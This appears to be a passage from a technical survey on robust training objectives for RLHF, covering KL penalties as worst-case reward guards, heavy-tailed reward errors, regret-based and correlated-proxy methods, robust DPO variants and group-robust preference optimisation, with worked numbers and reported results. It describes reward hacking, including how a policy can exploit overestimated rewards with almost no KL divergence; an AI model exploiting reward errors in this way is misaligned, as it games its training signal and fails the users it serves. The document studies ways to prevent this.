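An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. A developer can guard against such errors by choosing a set of plausible rewards around the learned one, without assigning them probabilities, and training the policy for the worst reward in the set. But a set wide enough to contain the true reward also contains many absurd ones, and a policy trained for the worst of them may improve very little.

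### The guard inside a KL penalty

A KL penalty already provides a guard of this kind. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that subtracting a convex penalty from the expected reward is equivalent to training against an adversary who changes the reward. For a single response and a KL penalty, the equivalence is

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = min over r′ of { E_π[r′] + β log E_ref[ exp((r − r′)/β) ] },

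where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. The adversary replaces r with r′ to lower the policy's average reward, and the second term is the price of the change. Lowering every reward by the same amount costs exactly that amount, so the adversary gains nothing from it. Lowering the reward of one response is cheap at first if the reference policy rarely gives it, but for large cuts each further unit costs almost a full unit. The adversary's best choice is r′ = r − β log(π/π_ref), which lowers the reward of every response that training has made more likely.

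Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The adversary then lowers the first reward to 0.62 and raises the second to 0.62, so the policy gains nothing from preferring either one. Something similar happens over many steps. Under the conditions that Husain and colleagues state, the worst-case reward has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)] for some function V of the state, which makes all actions in a state equally good in the long run. They emphasise that the trained policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, but every policy is optimal for a reward of this form, so optimality alone is little reason to prefer the trained policy.

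The more useful consequence is a lower bound. If r* is the true reward, then

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − β log E_ref[ exp((r − r*)/β) ].

The last term doesn't depend on the trained policy. If it is small, raising the penalised objective also raises a lower bound on the true reward. A larger β protects against larger errors but pulls the trained policy more strongly towards the reference policy. This protection doesn't account for where the reward model is unreliable, because the adversary's penalty for changing a response's reward by a given amount depends only on how often the reference policy gives that response.

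### When errors have heavy tails

The floor disappears if very large overestimates are too common. For example, if the chance under the reference policy that the learned reward exceeds the true one by at least t is 1/t², the exponential average in the bound is infinite for every β. A policy can also exploit such errors with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, as the table shows for responses of average true quality.

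| Overestimate | Probability under reference policy | Probability after training | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1% | 10 | 0.082 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.003 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that whenever the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed, some policies can make the learned reward arbitrarily high and the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero while the true reward stays the same. This can't happen with normally distributed errors, because the KL divergence needed to make an overestimate of t more likely grows with t², while the gain in learned reward grows only with t.

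Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Heavy tails are therefore more a risk for future rewards than an explanation of the over-optimisation seen so far. Scores for texts of limited length also have a maximum, so real training can only approach the extreme case. Passing the score through a sigmoid, as in the experiments described earlier, rules out the unlimited gain.

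### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Suppose response A is known to be worth 0, while response B could be worth anything from −1 to 10. A policy that maximises its worst-case value chooses A, because B might be worth −1. Many people would call that too cautious, since choosing A could mean missing a gain of 10, while choosing B risks a loss of only 1. Regret captures this objection by measuring how much less the policy earns than the best policy would have earned under the same reward. The largest possible regret is 10 for A and 1 for B.

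The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues on regret in RLHF applies this idea to learned rewards. They begin with a Wasserstein ball of reward distributions around the learned reward. Since a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean of such a distribution, the ball reduces to a set of reward vectors. For one prompt with possible responses 1 to n and learned rewards r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ, the set under an ℓ1 budget contains every vector s with

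|s₁ − r̂₁| + … + |sₙ − r̂ₙ| ≤ ρ.

The two objectives are

- worst-case value: maximise over π the minimum over s of Σ π_i s_i;
- worst-case regret: minimise over π the maximum over s of { max_j s_j − Σ π_i s_i }.

Both inner problems have simple solutions. To lower the policy's value, the adversary spends the whole budget on the most likely response, which leaves

Σ π_i r̂_i − ρ · max_i π_i.

To create regret, the adversary picks a response i and raises its reward by ρ. This increases the best achievable reward by ρ but the policy's own reward by only ρπ_i. Cutting another response j would add only ρπ_j, which is never more than ρ(1 − π_i). The worst-case regret is therefore

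ρ + max_i { r̂_i − ρπ_i } − Σ π_i r̂_i.

Take three responses with learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and a budget of 1.

| Probabilities | Learned value | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | **0.40** | 0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.92 | 0.32 | **0.48** |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.07 |

Maximizing worst-case value leads to the second row, and minimizing worst-case regret leads to the third. Wang and colleagues call the rule behind the third row water-filling. The rule uses a threshold t, set so that the amounts by which rewards exceed t add up to ρ. Here ρ = 1 and t = 0.4, since 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Each response above the threshold gets a probability of (r̂_i − t)/ρ, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. Sometimes the threshold must be higher, and the best response then gets the leftover probability.

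The solution for worst-case value changes more abruptly with the budget. It divides the probability equally among the top k responses, where k maximises (the sum of their rewards − ρ)/k. The next table shows how both solutions change.

| Budget ρ | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | (0.83, 0.17, 0) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | (0.60, 0.40, 0) |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.53, 0.43, 0.03) |
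| 10 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.37, 0.35, 0.27) |

At a budget of 2, optimizing worst-case value no longer distinguishes the best response from the worst, but optimizing worst-case regret still almost never gives the worst one. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, even if the gaps between their rewards are wrong, the regret solution earns at least as much true reward as the value solution.

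Over-optimisation, though, usually involves a reward model that ranks the top responses in the wrong order. If the first response is overrated by 1, the true rewards are 0, 0.8 and 0, so the value solution earns 0.40 and the regret solution 0.32. The value solution has its worst regret, 0.6, when the first response is underrated and truly worth 2, because it gives that response only half the probability. Minimising regret gives this missed opportunity as much weight as a disappointment, so it suits a developer who wants the best use of an imperfect reward model but not one who needs a guaranteed minimum.

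How cautious each objective is also depends on the shape of the set of possible rewards. Suppose each of the three rewards can change by up to 0.5, independently of the others. Every policy's worst-case value is then its learned value minus 0.5, so maximizing worst-case value selects the same policy as maximizing learned value. Minimizing worst-case regret still gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), because a limit of ρ on each response's reward change gives the same solution as a total budget of 2ρ.

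### Regret in training

A language model has too many possible responses to compute the exact solution, so Wang and colleagues turn the regret formula into a bonus. The formula's gradient adds ρ to the reward of the response with the highest r̂_i − ρπ_i, which is one that scores well but that the policy seldom gives. The simple version of their algorithm gives the whole bonus to one response in each sampled group. The full version divides the bonus among the group in proportion to exp((r̂_i − ρπ_i)/τ), where τ is a temperature. It also increases the budget as the policy moves away from the starting model. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary GRPO.

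The test used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. The learned reward came from a network with 184 million parameters, and a larger network provided the gold reward. The two networks gave the same response the higher score in 85.7% of 5,000 pairs. Each method used 300 updates, 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and the results are averages over five runs. The table gives the highest gold reward on held-out prompts and the learned reward at the same point in training, both as improvements over the starting model.

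| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Both regret methods far outperformed the worst-case value method. But the simple version, which follows the theory most directly, did worse than plain GRPO. The advantage over GRPO therefore depends on sharing the bonus and letting the budget grow, and Wang and colleagues chose the settings for both from a grid of trial runs. With a learned reward that agreed with the gold reward on 95.2% of pairs, all methods performed similarly.

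At its peak, the policy trained on worst-case value had changed about as much as the full regret policy, but in a less useful direction. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 33, compared with 32 for the full regret policy, and it had raised the learned reward by as much. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor result to excessive pessimism, but pessimism did not keep the policy close to the starting model. The less useful direction fits the tendency of worst-case value to give good and slightly less good responses equal probability.

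The comparison also leaves out the most common safeguard, a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues set it to zero for every method, arguing that it limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward. Coste and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made a large difference to their ensembles, so GRPO with a well-chosen penalty might have narrowed the gap.

### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

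*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the set by correlation instead of distance. A proxy is a reward that a designer uses in place of the true one. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of κ in situations the reference policy encounters, the set contains every reward function with that correlation with the proxy and a fixed mean and variance. The set doesn't limit the reward in situations the reference policy never encounters.

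Rescale the proxy P to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and do the same for the true reward. Every reward in the set then has the form

R = κP + √(1 − κ²) · W,

where W also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The adversary chooses W, and the resulting worst-case value is

κ E_π[P] − √(1 − κ²) · √( χ² − E_π[P]² ).

Here χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the variance, under the reference policy, of the ratio between how often the two policies take each action in each state. Part of that movement follows the proxy, and W can't reduce the reward for that part because W is uncorrelated with P. Subtracting E_π[P]² removes that part from the penalty.

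For example, suppose the reference policy gives four responses equal probability, their proxy rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and κ = 0.6. A policy that gives each of the two responses with proxy reward 1 half the time has χ² = 1 and E_π[P] = 1, so its penalty is zero and its worst-case value is 0.6. A policy that always gives the first response has the same expected proxy reward but χ² = 3, so its worst-case value is 0.6 − 0.8 × √2 ≈ −0.53. The adversary can give the first response a low true reward and the second a high one without changing the correlation. An earlier method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), subtracts a multiple of √χ², so it penalises the first policy too.

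A χ² penalty also handles heavy tails better than KL does. In the three rows of the earlier table, √χ² is about 10, 1,000 and 100,000, so it rises as fast as the learned reward. The penalty can control any error with finite variance, whereas the KL bound requires the exponential of the error to have a finite average.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on four simulated control problems and one text task. In the text task, a reward model with 70 million parameters provided the proxy reward and one with 8 billion provided the true reward. Their method and ORPO both need an estimate of the ratio between the trained policy's behaviour and the reference policy's, which they get from a network trained to tell the two policies apart. The original ORPO trains this network only briefly, so Liu and colleagues also ran a version that trains it for longer. In the table, the reference policy has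 a true reward of 0.

| Task | ORPO | ORPO, better ratio estimates | Max-min | Worst case, ORPO → max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 | −19,600 → −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 → −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | −27.5 → −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −1.5 → −1.4 |
| Text | 8.3 | – | 5.4 | −1.8 → −0.1 |

Max-min training improved the worst case on all five tasks. Compared with the original ORPO, it lowered the true reward on three tasks and raised it on two, including pandemic policy, where ORPO did worse than the reference policy. The middle column suggests that much of this difference comes from the ratio estimates. When the ratio network was trained equally thoroughly for both methods, max-min did at least as well as ORPO on all four control tasks. With better estimates, the penalty covers more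 of the policy's movement, which makes both methods more cautious.

The last column also shows that the optimisation failed to solve the max-min problem. The reference policy has a worst-case value of exactly 0, because both terms in the formula are zero for it, so an exact solution would have a worst-case value of at least 0. All five trained policies had negative worst-case values. They also gained true reward by moving away from the reference policy, so solving the max-min problem more exactly might have made them too cautious to be useful.

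### Softer forms of caution

A developer can also give the worst case only part of the weight. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, maximise w times the policy's value under a nominal reward plus (1 − w) times its value under the worst of several rewards. BROIL makes the same compromise, but with CVaR instead of a minimum. The rewards in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* come from one network with five output heads, each giving a mean and a standard deviation. For each response, the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward. Yan, Lou and colleagues object to using the worst case alone because it often gives mediocre results everywhere and depends heavily on how well the set of rewards describes the real uncertainty.

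Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained at six values of w and tested on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 1.0 points higher at w = 0.4, and 1.4 points higher at w = 0.6, than with the nominal reward alone. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.4 and 2.0 points. Some caution therefore seems to help more as training continues, though these benchmarks don't measure whether people prefer the answers.

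Another of their experiments suggests that part of the gain has a simpler cause, a weaker training signal. When all five heads gave random scores, training on the lowest score damaged the model less than training on a single random score, and constant scores damaged it least. The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution varies only about two-thirds as much as a single draw, so taking the minimum weakens the signal even when the minimum contains no information about which rewards are wrong.

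Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, direct caution at individual responses. A reward error does most harm in GRPO when it moves a response to the wrong side of its group's average, which reverses the direction of the update. Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of features from the network's last layer, so one can ask how far the weights must move before a response crosses the average. That distance is

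d_i = |A_i| / ‖h_i − h̄‖,

where A_i is the response's score minus the group average, h_i is its feature vector and h̄ is the average feature vector of the group. If the weights can move by up to ρ, the worst-case value of A_i is (1 − ρ/d_i)·A_i, which replaces A_i in training.

For example, two responses may both score 1 above the average, with feature vectors at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's. Their values of d are 0.5 and 0.1. At ρ = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its influence, while the second's is multiplied by −1, so training makes it less likely despite its high score. Choosing one worst-case set of weights for all responses would not separate the two this way because, as Ono and colleagues show, it adds a single correction to the gradient, the same for reliable and unreliable responses. In theory, a separate adversary for each response is more pessimistic than a shared one,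 but here it weakens responses less when their direction is more secure.

A stronger model judged the outputs, and sign-certified training had the highest win rate in five of six combinations of task and model. With a 1-billion-parameter model, its summaries won 60% of comparisons against human-written ones, compared with 21% for ordinary GRPO training and 47% for the best of the other methods. The gain shrank to about one percentage point for a 3-billion-parameter model on the same task, where ordinary training already won 90%. Sign-certified training still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty's weight β was 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both sign-certified and ordinary training.

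### How large should the set be?

An uncertainty set large enough to contain the true reward can be too large to be useful. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by 0.1 on average over every text the model could produce. If there are n such texts, an ℓ1 set needs a budget of 0.1n to contain the true reward. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish with similar low scores. With that budget, maximizing worst-case value means choosing a text uniformly at random, because only spreading probability over all n texts limits how much the adversary can lower the expected reward. Minimizing worst-case regret means almost always giving the top-scoring response, because no policy can hedge against a huge reward hidden in any one of n texts. Wang and colleagues avoid these extremes by rescaling the budget and the probabilities to each group of 16 sampled responses. The exact solution then guides the algorithm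 but no longer provides a guarantee about all responses.

They justify the growing budget with an inequality. The average size of the reward error under the trained policy is at most

(1/λ) · { KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[ exp(λ · error) ] },

so they treat the second term as a constant and make the budget grow in proportion to KL. With heavy-tailed errors, the second term is infinite and the argument fails. They suggest choosing the initial budget by comparing learned and gold scores on a small set of responses from the starting model. That comparison comes before training reaches the responses where errors are likely to be largest. It can also overstate the error that matters. If one reward model scores all three responses to a prompt 1 point higher than the other, the ℓ1 distance is 3, although the two agree perfectly about which response is better and by how much.

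Liu and colleagues chose κ by training at several values and keeping the policy with the best worst-case value. This rule doesn't require the true reward, but a higher κ usually makes the worst case less severe, so worst-case values at different settings of κ are not directly comparable. The choice of κ had a large effect in the tomato task, where max-min training reached an unscaled true reward of 8.24 at κ = 0.4 but only 0.13 at κ = 0.1 and 0.37 at κ = 0.9, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. Liu and colleagues propose labelling a sample with true rewards to estimate the correlation and its confidence interval. A developer could then set κ to the lower end of that interval.

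In two of their tasks, a policy did well even though the set of rewards it was trained against excluded the true reward. A variant of the method uses a smaller set, in which the adversary can choose only weighted sums of the proxy's features. Both true rewards lie outside this set, because the pandemic task's true reward includes a political cost that the proxy omits, and the traffic task's true reward uses commuting time where the proxy uses speed. Training with the smaller set still raised the true reward from 1.3 to 3.7 in the pandemic task and from 12.7 to 16.5 in the traffic task. The benefit of less cautious training outweighed the harm from the missing feature, though this was not guaranteed.

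Ono and colleagues set ρ in each batch so that a fixed fraction of responses gets a negative factor. At a fraction of 0.4, training reverses the direction for 40% of responses, however accurate the reward model is. They chose this fraction and the settings of the methods they compared by the gold model's win rate, which a developer without a gold model can't do. They also found that responses with a larger d_i more often had the same sign under the learned and gold rewards. This supports using d_i to rank responses by reliability but doesn't show how large ρ should be.

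Yan and colleagues compared their five heads' scores with annotated scores in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that also supplied some of the heads' training data. A single head scored too high about as often as too low, while the minimum of the five was usually too low, as a cautious bound should be on familiar responses. The comparison did not include responses from a policy trained against the heads.

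These checks test ranking, average error or a one-sided bound, which are all weaker than testing whether the true reward lies in the set. Experiments with a gold model could test that directly by aligning the scales of the learned and gold rewards at several points in training, measuring the distance between them on fresh responses, and counting how often it exceeds ρ. The result would show whether a policy performed poorly because the set was too large or because it left out the true reward.

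## How do robust objectives prepare a model for users unlike those in its training data?

A set of plausible rewards guards against errors in a reward model's scores. But a reward model that is accurate for the people who labelled its training data can still be wrong for later users, who may ask about other subjects or want different answers. If every label is sincere and only the population changes, the uncertainty is about the distribution of prompts and preferences, and a robust objective can use an ambiguity set around that distribution too.

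### A ball around the training comparisons

A training example z for direct preference optimization (DPO) consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. Xu and colleagues replace the average DPO loss with a worst case:

min over θ of max over P of E_P[ ℓ(z; θ) ],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, ℓ is the DPO loss on one example, and P is any distribution within a radius ρ of the training distribution. Because z is the whole example, this one ball allows for new prompts, new responses and new preferences.

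If KL divergence defines the ball, the worst distribution is again an exponential tilt, here towards high losses, and the radius determines its temperature. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic method, KLDPO, simplifies this by fixing the temperature τ and weighting each example in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is its loss. At τ = 1, an example with a loss of 2.13 gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.13.

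Ordinary DPO already gives misranked pairs more weight, but only up to a limit. The margin m is the policy's implicit reward for the preferred response minus its implicit reward for the rejected one. DPO weights each pair's contribution to the update by σ(−m), which never exceeds 1. KLDPO at τ = 1 uses a weight proportional to e^(−m), which has no upper limit. A pair with a margin of −2 therefore gets 55 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2 in KLDPO, compared with 7.4 times in DPO.

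Where people disagree, this weighting makes the policy less decided. Suppose a share p of labellers prefers response A to response B, and the policy can choose its margin freely for each prompt. DPO settles on a margin of log(p/(1 − p)) in favour of A. KLDPO settles on

τ/(1 + τ) · log( p/(1 − p) ).

For p = 0.8, the margin is 1.39 under DPO, 0.69 under KLDPO at τ = 1, and 0.13 under KLDPO at τ = 0.1. But if every recorded label favours short answers, no KL radius is large enough to include a user who prefers long ones.

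A Wasserstein ball can include such a user. Xu and colleagues approximate its worst case with a gradient penalty and call the method WDPO:

average DPO loss + ρ₀ · √( average of ‖∇_z ℓ(z; θ)‖² ).

The gradient measures how much the loss would change if the example changed slightly, so the penalty discourages rankings that depend on small details of the input. The result behind this approximation applies when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples, but the experiments used fixed radii of 0.005 and 0.01. The loss can't be differentiated with respect to text directly, so the algorithm uses a numerical representation of the text.

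### What the error bounds assume

With n comparisons, the parameters learned by WDPO or KLDPO differ from the best robust ones by at most order n^(−1/4). For plain DPO, the distance is of order n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO.

Both bounds assume a log-linear policy, in which the log probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt, and the weights have bounded size. The robust bounds also assume that the two responses in a pair differ enough in every feature direction under every distribution in the ball, not just in the training data. A larger ball makes this condition harder to satisfy. The KL bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss divided by the smallest temperature. All of these results concern how close the learned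 parameters are to those that unlimited data would give. They don't measure how well the resulting policy would serve a particular population.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in the proof. Xu and colleagues show that the sample loss is close to the true loss for parameters fixed in advance, but then apply that result to parameters chosen with the same sample. Closing the gap requires a bound that holds for all parameters at once. Sahu and Wells supply one for their own method, and under extra conditions they prove that its error falls as n^(−1/2), as in non-robust training. In their introduction they extend this faster rate to WDPO and KLDPO, but in their conclusion they only conjecture it for DPO losses. The n^(−1/4) rate may therefore come from the method of proof rather than from robustness.

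### Tests with simulated shifts

Xu and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on preferences between emotions. A classifier scored each text for anger and fear, and the training labels came from a reward with a weight of 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear. At test time, the weight on anger ranged from 0 to 1. DPO performed best near the training weights and got much worse as the weight on anger increased, while the performance of WDPO and KLDPO stayed roughly constant. Sahu and Wells repeated this design and describe the improvement of WDPO and KLDPO over DPO as modest.

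The next experiment used LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 qualities. Each training run gave equal weight to two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity. The test used five scores, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores for all three training pairs. However, the qualities probably overlap, so a policy that wrote better answers in general would also do better on all five.

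The largest experiment used ArmoRM to select the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, and evaluated the trained models on the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests. The table gives percentage accuracy for DPO, then KLDPO, with τ = 0.05, 0.005 and 0.01 for the three models respectively.

| Test | LLaMA 1B | LLaMA 3B | LLaMA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 48 → 56 | 55 → 74 | 62 → 75 |
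| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 35 → 36 | 45 → 46 | 50 → 51 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 8 → 8 | 8 → 19 | 3 → 22 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27 → 26 | 24 → 26 | 29 → 31 |
| Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | 35 → 32 | 36 → 35 | 44 → 36 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 17 → 18 | 30 → 32 | 33 → 37 |

Instruction-following improved at every model size, and mathematics improved greatly for the two larger models. Science and mixed reasoning hardly changed, and multistep reasoning got worse, by eight points for the largest model. WDPO produced smaller gains. On the 3B model it raised instruction-following to 62% but lowered mathematics to 6%. It also needs two gradient calculations per step, and Xu and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run it on the 8B model.

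The DPO results look suspiciously weak, since the 8B model scores lower in mathematics than the 3B one. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) also trained these models with plain DPO on ArmoRM's labels, for one pass through the data. Their 8B model reached 75.4% on instruction-following and 19.5% in mathematics, about the same as KLDPO in the table. Their 3B model reached 61.5% and 21.4%, so at that size KLDPO is still ahead only on instruction-following. Much of the apparent gain may come from avoiding damage that Xu and colleagues' DPO runs did to the models. The leaderboard tests skills, so it gives only indirect evidence about users with different preferences.

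At the low temperatures KLDPO uses, a few examples can dominate an update. At τ = 0.005, an example whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. This weighting is useful only if the heavily weighted examples resemble what future users want. The next section covers what happens if their labels are wrong.

### Reweighting whole groups

A developer who knows which group each labeller belongs to can use a much smaller ambiguity set. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest:

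min over π of max over g of L_DPO(π, D_g),

where D_g contains the comparisons from group g. The adversary can mix the groups in any proportions, but can't single out examples within a group.

The algorithm, Group Robust Preference Optimization, gives each group a weight. At each step it draws a comparison from some group g and multiplies that group's weight by

exp( η · (N/N_g) · loss ),

where N_g of the N comparisons come from group g and η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the policy with a gradient multiplied by the group's new weight and by N/N_g. That ratio compensates for drawing small groups less often. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.4 and 0.7. If these losses didn't change, then at η = 0.01 the second group would have about 20 times the weight of the first after 1,000 steps. In practice, the extra weight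 lowers the second group's loss, and the weights settle. For convex losses, which include the case where only the last layer of the network is trainable, the gap to the best worst-group loss falls as 1/√T after T steps.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the robust method against weighting each comparison inversely to the size of its group. They used two artificial groups with 300 comparisons in total and repeated each test 20 times. Weighting did nearly as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size. But when the groups were equally large and one was harder to learn, weighting was identical to ordinary training, and only the robust method helped.

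Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The "preferred" response to each question was a country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Over five runs, the robust version improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. The two countries that gained weight during training were already behind before preference training began, which the researchers attribute to the base model.

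This test uses real differences between people, but the method protects only the majority view in each country, because the labels leave out everyone who chose a less popular answer. The guarantee extends to a sixth country only if its preferences resemble a mixture of the other five. Ramesh and colleagues add that the method has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

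Group labels are often missing. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) infers them during reinforcement learning. A classifier splits the model's outputs into two groups whose average returns differ as much as possible, and the policy then maximises its average return minus a multiple of the variance between the groups. Like the mean-variance objective, this objective can rise when the better group's return falls, even if the other group gains nothing. If the groups have returns of 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so with a coefficient of 1 the objective is 1. Lowering the better group's return to 2 raises the objective to 1.25.

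### The worst-off group or the average user

Suppose 80% of users prefer response A to response B, the other 20% prefer B, and the prompt doesn't reveal which kind of user is asking. The table shows the best margin under each objective and the resulting DPO losses. The last column gives the odds of answering A instead of B at β = 0.1, if the reference policy assigns both responses equal probability.

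| Objective | Margin for A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss | Odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1,000 to 1 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Worst group | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 to 1 |

Fully protecting the minority raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.69 and leaves the policy where it started. A milder compromise changes the losses but hardly changes the responses users see. At τ = 1, the policy still gives A almost every time because β is small.

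The conflict between groups disappears if the prompt names the user's group, as in Ramesh and colleagues' method. The policy can then answer each group differently, so the policy that is best for every group is also best for the worst-off one. Robust training still helps when groups compete for the model's limited capacity or training time. But the prompt must also name the user's group in deployment, which may be impossible or unwelcome.

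A group's loss can also be high because its members disagree, rather than because training has neglected them. If they split evenly on every question, no policy can get the group's average loss below 0.69. For a group that splits 95 to 5, the minimum is about 0.20. Reducing the second group's loss below 0.69 therefore doesn't improve the worst-group objective, although that loss could still fall a lot. Subtracting each group's minimum loss from its actual loss would turn the objective into a kind of regret, but the developer would first have to estimate those minimums.

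MaxMin-RLHF (2024), as Xu and colleagues describe it, applies the worst case to rewards instead. It infers subpopulations from the data, learns a reward model for each and trains a policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off subpopulation. Suppose the majority gives A, B and a third response, C, rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6, and the minority gives them 0, 1 and 0.6. Max-min training chooses C, which gives both groups a reward of 0.6, whereas choosing A or B with equal probability would give both an average of 0.5. Group-robust DPO can favour such a compromise only if its training comparisons include responses like C. However, max-min training needs rewards on a common scale, as the minimum over an ensemble does. Otherwise, adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group appears worst off. The DPO loss avoids this problem because it depends only on differences between rewards.

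Optimizing for the average user is reasonable when errors are minor and the training population matches the deployed model's users. The case for optimizing for the worst-off group is stronger when a bad answer does serious harm, or when the group is small in the data but may be large in deployment. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the max-min objective may be too conservative. They describe a version with an adjustable trade-off between the worst group and the average, but leave the choice of trade-off to future work.

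### Robustness during online training

DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, which the policy may no longer produce later in training. Sahu and Wells therefore make an online method robust. At each iteration the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The next policy minimises

( (1/η) · [change in log π(y₁|x) − change in log π(y₂|x)] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] )².

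If the rewards differ by 2 and η = 0.5, the log odds between the two responses should move by 1. The robust version minimises the squared error from this target under the worst distribution in a ball around the current batch. Sahu and Wells use Wasserstein, KL and χ² balls. The worst distribution in the χ² ball raises an example's weight in proportion to how far its loss exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially as in the KL ball.

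Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters were trained on one set of prompts, with rewards from ArmoRM, and tested on a different dataset of human comparisons. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which training made the human-preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Ambiguity set | DPO, 1B / 8B | Online regression, 1B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 / 72.9 | 73.8 / 75.0 |
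| Wasserstein | 73.5 / 74.2 | 76.1 / 76.9 |
| KL | 74.1 / 75.4 | 76.4 / 77.3 |
| χ² | – | 77.3 / 78.0 |

Every robust version did better than its ordinary counterpart. With stated uncertainties of 1.1 to 1.6 points, WDPO's gains are too small to be convincing, but the χ² version's gains are about twice the uncertainty. Moving from DPO to online regression helped about as much as making DPO robust. But the reward still comes from a model of the original labellers. The ball covers prompts and responses on which the policy fits that reward badly, but it doesn't account for new users who would reward something else.

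### Robustness to parts of a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) addresses changes in wording, language and difficulty rather than changes in taste. The method builds on an existing version of PPO that rewards individual tokens. It cuts each response into at most eight spans at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%, which are often points where one reasoning step ends and another begins. Robust training then gives extra weight to spans with a high PPO loss. At the start of an update, this loss is high when a span turned out worse than the critic predicted, so the method concentrates on learning from mistakes.

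Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on programming, and compared the models' accuracy with that of the version without a robust step.

| Test | Ordinary | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| The same in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
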